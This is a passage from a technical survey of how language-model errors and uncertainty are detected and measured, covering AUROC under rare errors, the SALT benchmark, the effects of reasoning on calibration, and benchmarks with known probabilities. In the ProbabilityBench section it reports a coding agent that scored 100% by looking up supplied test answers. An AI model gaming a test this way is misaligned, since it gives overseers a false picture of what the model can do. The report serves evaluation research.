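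A random sample of 800 sums would contain about eight errors, too few for a probe to learn from. A detector that labeled every answer correct would be 99% accurate but detect no errors, a problem that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes for rare events in general. Having so few errors would also make AUROC estimates imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07 with eight errors among 800 answers, and about 0.01 with 400 errors.

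Sun and colleagues avoided this by running the model on a very large number of sums and selecting a balanced set. Collecting 400 errors at this rate takes about 38,000 sums, which is practical only because a program does the labelling. But accuracy on a balanced set greatly overstates how often a flag would be correct in ordinary use. If a detector catches a share d of the errors and wrongly flags a share f of the right answers, and a share r of all answers are wrong, then

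share of flags that are correct = d × r / [d × r + f × (1 − r)].

If the detector is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers (d = 0.95, f = 0.05), 95% of its flags on the balanced set are correct. On all 319,972 sums, it would catch about 3,160 errors but also flag about 15,800 right answers, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than 1% of the right answers.

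This also happens with other kinds of error. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for made-up citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

AUROC does not reveal the problem because it does not depend on how common errors are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes this as an advantage when comparing models with different error rates. It also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flags that are correct as the detector catches more errors. For a random detector, that area equals the error rate, so it would be about 0.01 here, while the AUROC would be 0.5.

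Balanced training also distorts a probe's probabilities. If a probe calibrated on the balanced set gives an answer a 90% chance of being wrong, the odds are 9 to 1. Correcting for the real error rate of 1.04% multiplies those odds by 0.0104/0.9896, which lowers the chance to about 9%. This correction does not change AUROC.

Another solution is to use longer numbers, which makes errors more common. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Many errors came from misaligning the two numbers. Many others were wrong carries in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where 10 is the smallest sum that needs a carry.

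These carrying errors occurred largely independently. If each column that adds up to 9 or 10 has probability p of a carrying error, a sum with n such columns avoids them all with probability about (1 − p)ⁿ. In random numbers, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. If p is 1%, about 17% of 100-digit sums would contain a carrying error, compared with 4% of 20-digit sums.

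Researchers can therefore choose roughly how many errors they get, but if a test mixes lengths, a detector could do well just by counting digits. Keeping the length fixed prevents this. A detector that works on long sums may also miss the rarer errors on short ones. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that even strong models sometimes make such errors.

Giving a model tools changes the kinds of errors it makes. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that commercial models often run code for large calculations. Bie and colleagues found that a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code tool was much more accurate, and that its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying its result incorrectly. A probe trained on mistakes in addition without tools might not detect either kind of error.

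### The last digit of a product

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, 592 × 392 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4. A model that knows its multiplication tables could therefore get this digit right even if it got all the others wrong.

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, found that three small open models often failed to do so. To measure confidence, they ran each model 100 times with a random 10% of its internal units switched off and counted how often it produced the correct digit. They tested each model both when it wrote the whole product itself and when it was given all the correct earlier digits. The figures below are averages over ten products of two five-digit numbers.

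| Model | Last digit after the model's own digits | Last digit after correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The models were much more confident about the first digit, with confidence between 0.86 and 0.99 on the same products, even though computing it exactly can require the whole multiplication. They may have estimated it by rounding. For example, 600 × 400 gives the correct first digit for 592 × 392.

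The rise in confidence on the last digit suggests that a model's internal state depends on whether the digits already written are right. Gambardella and colleagues speculate that a model that has made one error may go on to make more. If so, a detector could use low confidence on an easy digit as a sign of an earlier mistake.

Their experiment does not prove this, because they never supplied deliberately wrong digits. The supplied digits may have helped partly by showing the model how long the answer should be, since the models often ended the number too early. For 592 × 392, the most common output in the sixth position was the end of the number. The averages are also uncertain, because there were only ten products of each size. Mistral's 0.55 has a standard deviation of 0.35, and for two of the 16 combinations of factor lengths, its confidence was slightly lower with the correct digits.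 A clearer test would change one middle digit, keep the length the same, and measure whether confidence in the last digit falls.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in chains of two to four calculations. A program replaced one intermediate result with a wrong one, such as a number that was one too high or ten times too large. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes separated the altered chains from the unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98, so wrong numbers earlier in the text clearly affect the activations.

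However, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the model's final answer wrong. The researchers had trained them to recognise planted errors, so a probe trained to predict wrong final answers might do better. Stated confidence was also a poor predictor. The models almost always chose one of the two ends of the scale, and they were wrong about equally often at both.

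## Long answers that can be checked piece by piece

One label is enough for a sum, but a long answer can be right in most places and wrong in a few. If a model gets 29 of a matrix's 30 entries right, neither a "wrong" label nor a single detector score for the whole matrix shows which entry is wrong. Someone correcting the answer needs a score for each part, and testing those scores requires a label for each part.

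Researchers often get such labels by splitting the text into claims and having a language model judge each one, which reintroduces the judging errors described earlier. The SALT benchmark, short for Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target, avoids these errors because its answers are computable. Amit and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, with results for more than 50 models. The smallest have half a billion parameters, and the largest include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

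### The tasks

The main results come from six tasks. A unit is the smallest part of an answer that means something by itself, such as one entry of a matrix.

| Task | What the model has to write | Questions | Units | Units per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a new input | 148 | 1,934 | 13 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from given formulas, with that value | 400 | 8,410 | 21 |
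| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 | 29 |
| DNA translation | The complementary strand, swapping A with T and C with G | 300 | 28,972 | 97 |
| Words collection | Every word of one category in a passage, such as colours, in order | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |

More than half of the 54,797 units come from the DNA task. To keep it from dominating, Amit and colleagues compute each measure separately for each task and then average the six results. The 863 matrix entries therefore count as much as the 28,972 DNA units, although results from so few entries are less certain. The matrix products are also short, averaging fewer than three entries each.

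Models can struggle to follow even a simple rule throughout a long answer. On average, they got 37.8% of the DNA units right, about the same as in logic (39.5%) and far less than in code (68.0%).

The paper reports two further tasks separately because limited computing power meant they ran on only some of the models. In ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, models often got many cells right in a grid that was wrong as a whole. In Maze, where each step of the shortest path is a unit, models that got more steps right tended to be worse at ranking their right steps above their wrong ones.

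### Matching by position

Suppose the task is to multiply a matrix with rows (9, 8) and (1, 6) by one with rows (7, 3) and (9, 4). The right answer has rows (135, 59) and (61, 27), but the model writes −135 instead of 135. Comparing single characters would count the digits 1, 3 and 5 as correct although the entry is badly wrong, and comparing whole matrices would ignore the three correct entries. SALT compares entries (units) and rows (lines), so here three of the four entries and one of the two rows are right.

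Because the script matches units by position, one omission can make many later units count as wrong. Suppose a passage mentions 20 colours and the model lists them all except the fifth. The first four words match, but the other 15 are each one place too early, so nearly all of them count as wrong. Precision, the share of written units that match, is about 21%, even though every word in the list is in the passage.

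Such labels can also penalize a detector unfairly. The model's one mistake was to leave out a word, and no unit in the written answer corresponds to that omission. The model may have had good reason to be confident in each of the 15 words, but a score that gives all 19 words the same high confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 on this answer.

Slips of this kind could explain much of the poor DNA result. If each unit is a single letter, a strand shifted by one place still matches the stored strand at about a quarter of positions by chance. If these slips were the only mistakes, an average precision of 37.8% would mean that models typically lost their place about a sixth of the way through.

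As an alternative, Amit and colleagues tried an alignment algorithm that gives one point for each match and no penalty for gaps, so it finds the longest sequence of units that both answers contain in the same order. They argue against it with an example where the stored answer is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3. They say alignment raises recall (the share of stored units found) from 20% to 40% but lowers precision from 50% to 40%. By their definition, however, precision after alignment is 100%, because both written units match.

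A better argument for strict matching is that alignment without a gap penalty gives credit for guessing when each unit has few possible values. Two long random strings drawn from four letters have a common subsequence about 65% as long as the strings, so a model that wrote random letters would score about 65% on DNA. This is much less of a problem for matrices, where two unrelated entries rarely match.

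### Finding the wrong part of an answer

When each answer has many units, AUROC can be computed by pooling the units from all answers or by comparing only units within the same answer. Suppose a detector gives every unit of an easy answer a score of 0.9 and every unit of a hard answer 0.2. If nine of ten units are right in the easy answer and one of ten in the hard one, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each answer it is 0.5, because all the units have the same score. The detector would help someone choose which answer to check, but it wouldn't help them find the errors within that answer.

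For many of the models, the AUROC for single units within an answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. Some of this weakness may come from the way the labels penalize omissions, but the scores of right and wrong units also overlapped heavily in matrix multiplication, where answers are short and units are less likely to shift position.

The scores ranked whole lines more accurately than single units. The difference was consistent across models (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹), but this comparison used pooled AUROC, so it does not show that the scores can find the wrong line within an answer. The gap was small for the DNA task and much larger for words collection, and Amit and colleagues do not claim to have a full explanation.

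Line length could explain part of it. Suppose every entry has a 90% chance of being right, and half the lines have two entries while the other half have eight. Short lines are completely right 81% of the time and long ones 43%. A score that only counted entries would have an AUROC of 0.70 on lines, but 0.5 on single entries. Adding up log-probabilities, which ranked best in SALT, benefits from this effect because it gives longer lines lower scores. Comparing lines of equal length would remove the effect.

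*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found the opposite in open-ended answers, where scoring single claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. One of its best methods checks whether other responses support each claim, whereas SALT's scores come from token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. The trouble with small units may therefore come from how they were scored rather than from their size.

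### Different winners for ranking and calibration

Amit and colleagues compared eight scores computed from token probabilities with several forms of stated confidence. They measured stated confidence with P(True) and by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1, either for the whole answer or for each unit in a list. They tested neither probes nor agreement among samples.

Token-based scores outperformed stated confidence on both ranking and calibration (p < 0.05). Each comparison between two scores used more than 500 pairs of results, matched by model, task and prompt. With that many pairs, even a small advantage can be statistically significant, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

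The sum of log-probabilities was the best score for ranking. Several token-based scores were almost tied on calibration. The main text puts the highest token probability in the unit slightly ahead, while the appendices treat perplexity as the best. If a unit is a single token, all the scores based on its probability rank it the same way, so any differences between them must come from longer units. The sum has an advantage there because it falls with every extra digit, and long numbers probably contain more mistakes.

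*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) similarly found that no detector using a reasoning model's internal representations was best at both ranking and calibration.

A sum of log-probabilities must be mapped to the range from 0 to 1 before its ECE can be measured, because it is not a probability. Amit and colleagues tried three mappings. One standardises the scores and passes them through an S-shaped curve, and another rescales them linearly. The third, binned calibration, divides the range into 5, 10 or 100 intervals and replaces each score with the share of correct units in its interval, measured on separate data. Binning gave the lowest ECE but made ranking worse.

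The five answers used earlier to illustrate AUROC show how this happens. The right ones had scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. Splitting the scores into two bins at 0.5 changes the top three to 0.67 and the other two to 0.50. ECE falls from 0.14 to 0, but AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.58, because right and wrong answers in the same bin are now tied. A system can avoid this trade-off by sorting units by their raw scores and showing users the binned values.

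Raw scores also become less calibrated as an answer goes on. The ECE of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. This could happen if a model loses its place but keeps assigning high probabilities to its tokens.

### Why reasoning can make ranking worse

To measure the effect of reasoning, Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one trained to reason before answering and one not. They also tested ordinary models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for intermediate steps. In every case, they scored only the final answer.

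They report that reasoning raised precision by 78.2%, improved ECE by 60.8% and lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so a model with an AUROC of 0.70 would drop to 0.54, which is close to chance. An appendix gives median changes for reasoning-trained models. Precision again rose by about 78%, but ECE improved by only about 16% and AUROC fell by about 5%, which would take 0.70 to 0.67. The median drop in AUROC was about 2% for chain-of-thought prompting alone and 11.6% for reasoning models given such a prompt. AUROC typically fell in all three cases, but by less than the headline 23.3%.

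The gain in calibration seems to come from higher accuracy. Amit and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of reasoning on ECE into a part that works through precision and a direct part. Overall, reasoning models had an ECE 0.082 lower than the others. The estimated effect through precision was −0.0995, and the direct effect was +0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.026 to 0.049. (The paper gives the p-value of the direct effect as 0.567 in one place and 0.798 in another, but neither is close to significant.)

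This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A related check in the same appendix covered only nine reasoning models. The mediation analysis also assumes a straight-line relation between precision and ECE, but the paper's results show a V shape, in which ECE falls as precision rises to about 0.6 and then increases. Accuracy probably explains much of the gain, but there could also be a modest direct effect in either direction.

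Higher accuracy might also explain the fall in AUROC. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) that AUROC for error detection is not comparable between models, because each model makes different errors for its detector to find. If reasoning corrects the errors that were easy to detect, the remaining errors will be harder to detect, even if the confidence scores are just as good as before.

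This effect could be large. Suppose, for example, that a model without reasoning gets 50 of 100 units right, and each unit has either high or low confidence.

| | Right, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Wrong, low confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| With reasoning | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.61 |

Here reasoning corrects 35 of the low-confidence errors and raises the model's confidence in those units, and nothing else changes. Accuracy rises by 70% and AUROC falls by 24%, close to the main figures for SALT. But the error rate among high-confidence units falls from 20% to 12%, so someone who accepts only those units is better off.

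*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), an earlier paper that shares two authors with SALT, responds to a related criticism of AUROC. It discusses an artificial model whose AUROC rises as its accuracy falls, because it gets more of its low-confidence answers wrong while its confidence scores stay the same. The paper replies that confidence would normally change along with the answer, and that this effect did not appear among the 523 real image classifiers it tested. That reply is less convincing for reasoning, because reasoning may well correct some kinds of errors more than others, whereas differences among image classifiers need not favour any particular kind.

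Holding difficulty fixed can test the explanation. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) does this for five models that answered the same items. In cases where one model was right and another wrong, it measures how often the score flags the model that erred. A score that reflects only how hard the item is for both models succeeds half the time. SALT allows a simpler test, because both versions of a model answer the same questions. Researchers could compute AUROC only on the units that both versions got right or both got wrong. In the example, both versions have an AUROC of 0.57 on those 65 units, so the entire drop comes from the change in errors. If a real reasoning model did worse than the other version on the shared units, the cause would be its confidence scores.

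Research on models that answer questions about images suggests that the scores do get worse. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that chain-of-thought prompting harmed token-based scores even when models identified pet breeds, where accuracy fell slightly, from 79.3% to 76.2%. On a ranking measure where random order scores 0 and perfect order scores 1, the score for total probability fell from 0.71 to 0.23.

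In another experiment, they kept the answers fixed, removed every mention of the model's final answer from the written reasoning for 3,900 questions, and recomputed that answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, almost back to the 0.498 the model had without reasoning. Removing the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Since no answer changed, the mix of errors cannot explain the improvement. Once the reasoning has stated an answer, the model mostly has to copy it, so the answer's probability is high whether or not it is right.

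The same thing probably happens in SALT, where a reasoning model may work out each matrix entry before copying it into the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar loss in text models and finds that more advanced detectors lose their usual advantage over perplexity. The drop in SALT therefore probably has both causes, but its published results do not show how much each contributes.

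Other kinds of score can improve with reasoning. In Welch and colleagues' tests on visual mathematics problems, the ranking score for agreement among ten samples rose from 0.345 to 0.684. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that stated confidence also improved on factual questions. On one set of trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.675 for a GLM model without reasoning and 0.777 for its reasoning counterpart, though the two models were almost equally accurate. On two sets of mathematics questions, however, the reasoning model had the lower AUROC.

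### Corrupting and repairing earlier units

Models make more mistakes late in an answer than early. In SALT, when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. This does not prove that one mistake causes another, because a hard question can produce errors throughout an answer, and a single omission can make nearly everything after it count as wrong.

Amit and colleagues tested for a causal effect by editing answers to the DNA task. They took a model's own answer up to a certain position, replaced some right units with random wrong ones or some wrong units with the right ones, and had the model write the next unit again. They compared the result with what the same model wrote at the same position after its unedited answer, to remove differences in difficulty between questions. The analysis covers 51,260 attempts, including 4,910 with unedited answers.

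This experiment depends on having computable answers. The program needs a unit's right value to repair it, and a value that is certainly wrong to corrupt it. It also has to label tens of thousands of newly written units. An edit must not change the right value of the next unit. Each DNA unit depends only on the input strand, so the 50th unit has the same right value whatever comes before it. In a biography, changing the year of birth in the first sentence would change which later ages are consistent with it, and someone would have to judge each new continuation. Even SALT's logic task would be less suitable, because a model may need earlier values to work out later ones.

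After adjusting for changes to the last ten units, corrupting the earlier answer lowered the next unit's chance of being right by 0.21 on average, while repairing it raised that chance by 0.08. Repairs may help partly by restoring the model's place in the strand. If its original answer skipped a letter, putting the right letter in every position also undoes the resulting shift.

The paper's estimates suggest that a recent mistake does more harm than an early one, although the paper concludes that errors across the whole answer matter more than recent ones. The estimated slope for the next unit's chance of being right was 0.37 for the share of right units in the whole answer so far and 0.19 for the share among the last ten. A recent mistake lowers both shares, while an early one lowers only the overall share. Suppose the answer so far has 50 right units. Corrupting the last ten lowers the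 recent share by 1 and the overall share by 0.2, so the next unit's chance of being right falls by about 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.26. Corrupting ten early units lowers it by only about 0.07. These figures are rough because the true curves are not straight lines.

Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, independently of earlier mistakes. The estimated chance of a correct unit dropped by 0.43 from the start of an answer to the longest answers tested, and 95% of that drop came within the first 67 units. Amit and colleagues call this a limited background effect because it levels off, but it is still large. In their fitted curves, a model whose earlier units are all correct has a 92% chance of getting the next one right near the start, but only about 23% in the longest answers. They did not vary length experimentally, so something else that changes with position could explain part of the drop.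 Their edits were also random, and natural errors could have different effects because they may cluster or resemble the right answer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect with running sums. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the new total. When they put more wrong totals into the conversation history, models without reasoning, including those with over 200 billion parameters, made more mistakes at turn 100. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

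In SALT, by contrast, reasoning models were also less likely to get a unit right when many earlier ones were wrong. That result comes from unedited answers, so hard questions and omissions could explain it. The tasks also differ in that the model could reason before every total in the running sums, but in SALT it reasons once and then writes the whole answer.

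## Tasks where the correct probability is known

Each digit, sum or matrix entry in the earlier tests has one correct value, so an ideal model would give that value a probability of 1. Other questions have more than one possible outcome. If a bag holds 98 red and 99 blue marbles and someone draws one without looking, an ideal model gives red a probability of 98/197, or 49.7%, and blue 50.3%. A test with a single right answer cannot show whether a model gives such outcomes the right probabilities.

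Suppose a model assigns blue a probability of 99.7% when only 50.3% of the marbles are blue. One draw will not reveal the mistake, because about half the time the marble is blue and the model looks almost perfect. Its log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome) is then 0.003, while the ideal model's is 0.69. Accuracy over many draws does not reveal the mistake either, because a model that always answers "blue" is right 50.3% of the time, while one that answers in proportion to the marbles is right 50.0% of the time.

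Average log loss over many draws from the same bag would reveal the error, at 2.89 for this model and 0.69 for the ideal one. The difference, 2.20, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p\* ‖ p) = Σ p\* log(p\*/p),

where p\* is the correct probability of each outcome and p is the model's. It is zero only when the two are equal. If p\* is known, nobody needs to draw any marbles to compute it.

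Questions about the world usually have only one outcome each, so researchers have to pool different questions to measure calibration. Errors can then cancel, as they do for a model that gives each of the trick coins described earlier a 50% chance of heads.

### Probabilities stated in the prompt

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested twelve models on such questions, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They filled in three sets of templates:

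- Colours (165,000 prompts): someone picks at random from objects of two colours, such as marbles or shirts.
- Word problems (33,600 prompts): the two options are other things, such as the species of tree that lightning strikes in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars.
- Distributions (4,500 prompts): someone draws a whole number uniformly from a range. If the range runs from 2 up to but not including 5, then 2, 3 and 4 should each get a third.

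A model can write the same word as several different tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front. Because this misses longer continuations that mean the same thing, they also checked the total probability of the listed options. For colours, that total was only 30% to 54% in the base models (before instruction tuning), so the main results cover the instruction-tuned versions.

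The paper measures error with the Wasserstein distance, where lower is better. In its worked example, this equals the straight-line distance between the correct list of probabilities and the model's list. When two options share all the probability, the distance is √2 times the error in either option's probability. The table compares models against simple rules that use only which number is larger or ignore the numbers.

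| Source of the probabilities | Colours | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the option with the larger number | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| A random split between 27/73 and 73/27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Best model on each set | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 100% on the option with the larger number | 0.47 | 0.44 |

No model did better than the random split on either set. Most of the models gave extreme probabilities, which the random split never does. In one example with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave red 99.7%. GPT-4o's average entropy on colours was 0.61 bits below the correct value, which averaged only a little over 0.8 bits. The distance also counts missing probability as error, so the word-problem scores are harder to interpret for the GPT models, which put less of their probability on the listed options there.

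Some models' probabilities also depended on factors other than the numbers, such as the order of the colours. When the prompt mentioned purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. When white came first, the model usually favoured the colour with more objects. With 51 purple and 98 white objects, the correct probability for purple is 34%. GPT-4o gave it 24.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 1.4%, GPT-4o mini 99.8% and Llama 3.1 8B 68.7%. Llama's figure rose to 95.5% after the two colours swapped places.

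The instruction-tuned models were told to match their probabilities to the numbers, so they should not put all the probability on the larger number as a best guess, even when asked for a single word. Purple would also be the wrong best guess when white objects are nearly twice as common.

Later studies found similar errors. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 assigned a probability of 99.9% to heads for a fair coin and about 92% to the number 4 for a fair die. Every answer was a possible outcome, so the model would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only validity.

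Models can often state the right distribution even when they do not sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, but gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution. In OLMo 2, an open model with published checkpoints, the sampling error grew at each stage of training after pretraining.

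Training on known probabilities can reduce the error. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalised it for those it produced too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct value.

### Exact probabilities for written cases

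The marble prompts give the numbers needed to calculate the probability. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test in which a model has to learn the probabilities from examples. Each case is a short memo, and the model estimates the chance that a paper will be accepted, that a company will default on its debts, or that an AI worker secretly passed on protected information.

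A program first draws a set of hidden facts from a known distribution and applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome. It then writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. Several hidden states can therefore lead to the same memo but different outcomes. The exact probability of a positive outcome, given the memo, is

(total probability of hidden states that give this memo and a positive outcome) ÷ (total probability of hidden states that give this memo).

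For example, one of the printed memos describes a theoretical paper with a sound argument and strong evidence but little novelty. Its eight weighted quality ratings add up to a score of 12.0. The rule accepts a paper without serious flaws if its score plus a hidden adjustment is at least 11.5. The adjustment is a whole number from −5 to 5, which is zero with probability 0.72 and positive or negative with probability 0.14 each. Only a negative adjustment leads to rejection, so the exact probability of acceptance is 0.86.

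In a harder setting, the memo omits novelty. The three possible levels of novelty have probabilities 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. They would give this paper scores of 12.0, 13.7 and 15.4, and chances of acceptance of 0.86, 0.98 and 0.995. The average of these chances, weighted by the probabilities of the novelty levels, is 0.93, the correct probability of acceptance given the shorter memo.

These probabilities also determine the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor can achieve from the memos. The best prediction for a memo with probability p is the more likely outcome, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). For the first memo above, that is 0.14. The Bayes error for the setting is the average of these error probabilities over all memos, weighted by how often each memo occurs.

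| Task | Least information hidden | Middle setting | Most information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Covert information transfer | 1.9% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Credit default | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

The program writes each visible fact with a fixed phrase, so the text contains the same information as the underlying data and the same probabilities apply to both. The memos include irrelevant details, such as page counts, and do not explain the rule.

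Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on the middle setting, with 25 labelled examples in each prompt. Eight were ordinary generative models, and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest KL divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two tasks. Decision models mostly gave the best results for their price.

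More examples did not always help. When the number of peer-review examples rose from zero to 50, the KL divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a decision model, but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model. Based on the published entropies, always stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would score about 0.36. With 50 examples, Luna therefore did slightly worse on average than this constant forecast, which ignores the memo, although its results varied a good deal between the three runs.

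### What ordinary labels would have missed

Exact probabilities also exposed cheating. The researchers had a coding agent write programs to predict the outcomes, and in one condition they gave it the test answers and told it to maximise accuracy on that test. One of its credit-default programs scored 100% by looking up the answers. Predictions based on the memos in that test could average at most 97.5% accuracy, so the perfect score alone was suspicious.

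The same predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1% when scored against the exact probabilities. Looking up answers lowers this figure because the program copies every unlikely outcome. If a paper with an 86% chance of acceptance was rejected in the test, the program predicts rejection, which would be right only 14% of the time for papers with that memo. Scoring against ordinary labels would have ranked this program above the best possible predictor that doesn't look up answers.

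The benchmark can also be used to test the measures themselves. Dai and colleagues treated the exact probabilities as a model's predictions and computed multicalibration error, the largest calibration gap in any of many subgroups. The true error is zero, but the measured error was positive in every finite sample. ECE has the same problem. If 100 answers each have an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points through chance alone. Small differences in ECE between detectors may therefore be due to chance.

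Estimates of the Bayes error, the lowest possible error, were also unreliable. Two standard methods, which compare each case with its nearest neighbours, often overestimated it, even with 4,000 cases. On real data, where the true value is unknown, such an overestimate could make a model seem to have no room to improve when it does.

### When high entropy is correct

An ideal model has an entropy of 0.69 for the marbles (in natural logarithms). A model that gives two dates for a historical event a probability of one half each has the same entropy, but one of its two answers is false. A detector that treats all entropy as a sign of error gives both cases the same score.

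Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

- 60 are facts that it knows. Its answers have an entropy of 0.1 and are all right.
- 20 are facts on which it guesses between two candidates. The entropy is 0.69, and 10 answers are wrong.
- 20 ask it to name a colour that someone might draw from the bag. The entropy is 0.69, and all the answers are valid.

A detector that flags every answer with an entropy above 0.5 flags 40 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Without the marble questions, it would flag 20, including the same 10 wrong answers. Adding the marble questions therefore halves the share of flagged answers that are wrong, from 50% to 25%, and lowers AUROC from 0.93 to 0.83.

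If the model instead gives blue 99.7% on every marble question, its entropy there drops to 0.02, so the detector no longer flags those answers and AUROC rises to 0.94. Because "blue" still counts as a valid answer, the detector appears to have improved even though the model's probabilities have become much worse. Labeling answers right or wrong is enough for finding false statements, but not for judging whether the model's uncertainty is appropriate.

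Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the distinction as

expected log loss = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

The first term is the entropy of the correct distribution, or aleatoric uncertainty, and the second measures the model's epistemic error. For the marbles, the ideal model's loss is 0.69 + 0, and the overconfident model's is 0.69 + 2.20.

They also prove that no score computed only from the model's answer distribution p can separate the two terms. For any p, the correct distribution could be p itself, in which case the epistemic error is zero. The correct distribution could also put all its probability on whichever of the K possible answers the model considers least likely. The model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the epistemic error is at least log K. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on p. The confidence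 C from the pi experiment avoids this limit by using a second answer to the same question.

Tomov and colleagues tested detectors on questions with several right answers, estimating p\* by counting how often Wikipedia connects each answer with the question. On a measure like AUROC, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 at ranking the models' epistemic errors on questions with one answer, but only 0.52 to 0.67 on two sets of questions with several answers. These p\* values are much less certain than those for marbles. Epistemic error also differs from hallucination, since a model that always names "heat" as a component of the fire triangle makes no false statement, but its answers don't match the Wikipedia counts.

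Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, instead tested whether detectors could find wrong answers. They rewrote the same 539 questions to have either one valid answer or several, and compared 16 detection methods on five models. All 16 did worse on the questions with several answers. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1, semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429 and stated confidence from 0.611 to 0.262. The detectors still had some ability to find false answers, which the near-chance results for epistemic error do not show.

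A detector could allow for this by first estimating whether a question has more than one reasonable answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining uncertainty scores with information about whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction across the models and datasets tested. This was often true even when a classifier had to predict which questions were ambiguous.

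## How digits and sums differ from facts about the world

A detector that finds false digits of pi or wrong sums may do better or worse on factual questions, because the errors arise in different ways. A model that gets a digit of pi wrong usually has not learned the digit, whereas a model that gets a sum wrong has both numbers in its prompt and miscalculates. Errors about the world can have either cause, but they can also come from false statements in the training text or flaws in the question.

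### Errors of recall and errors of calculation

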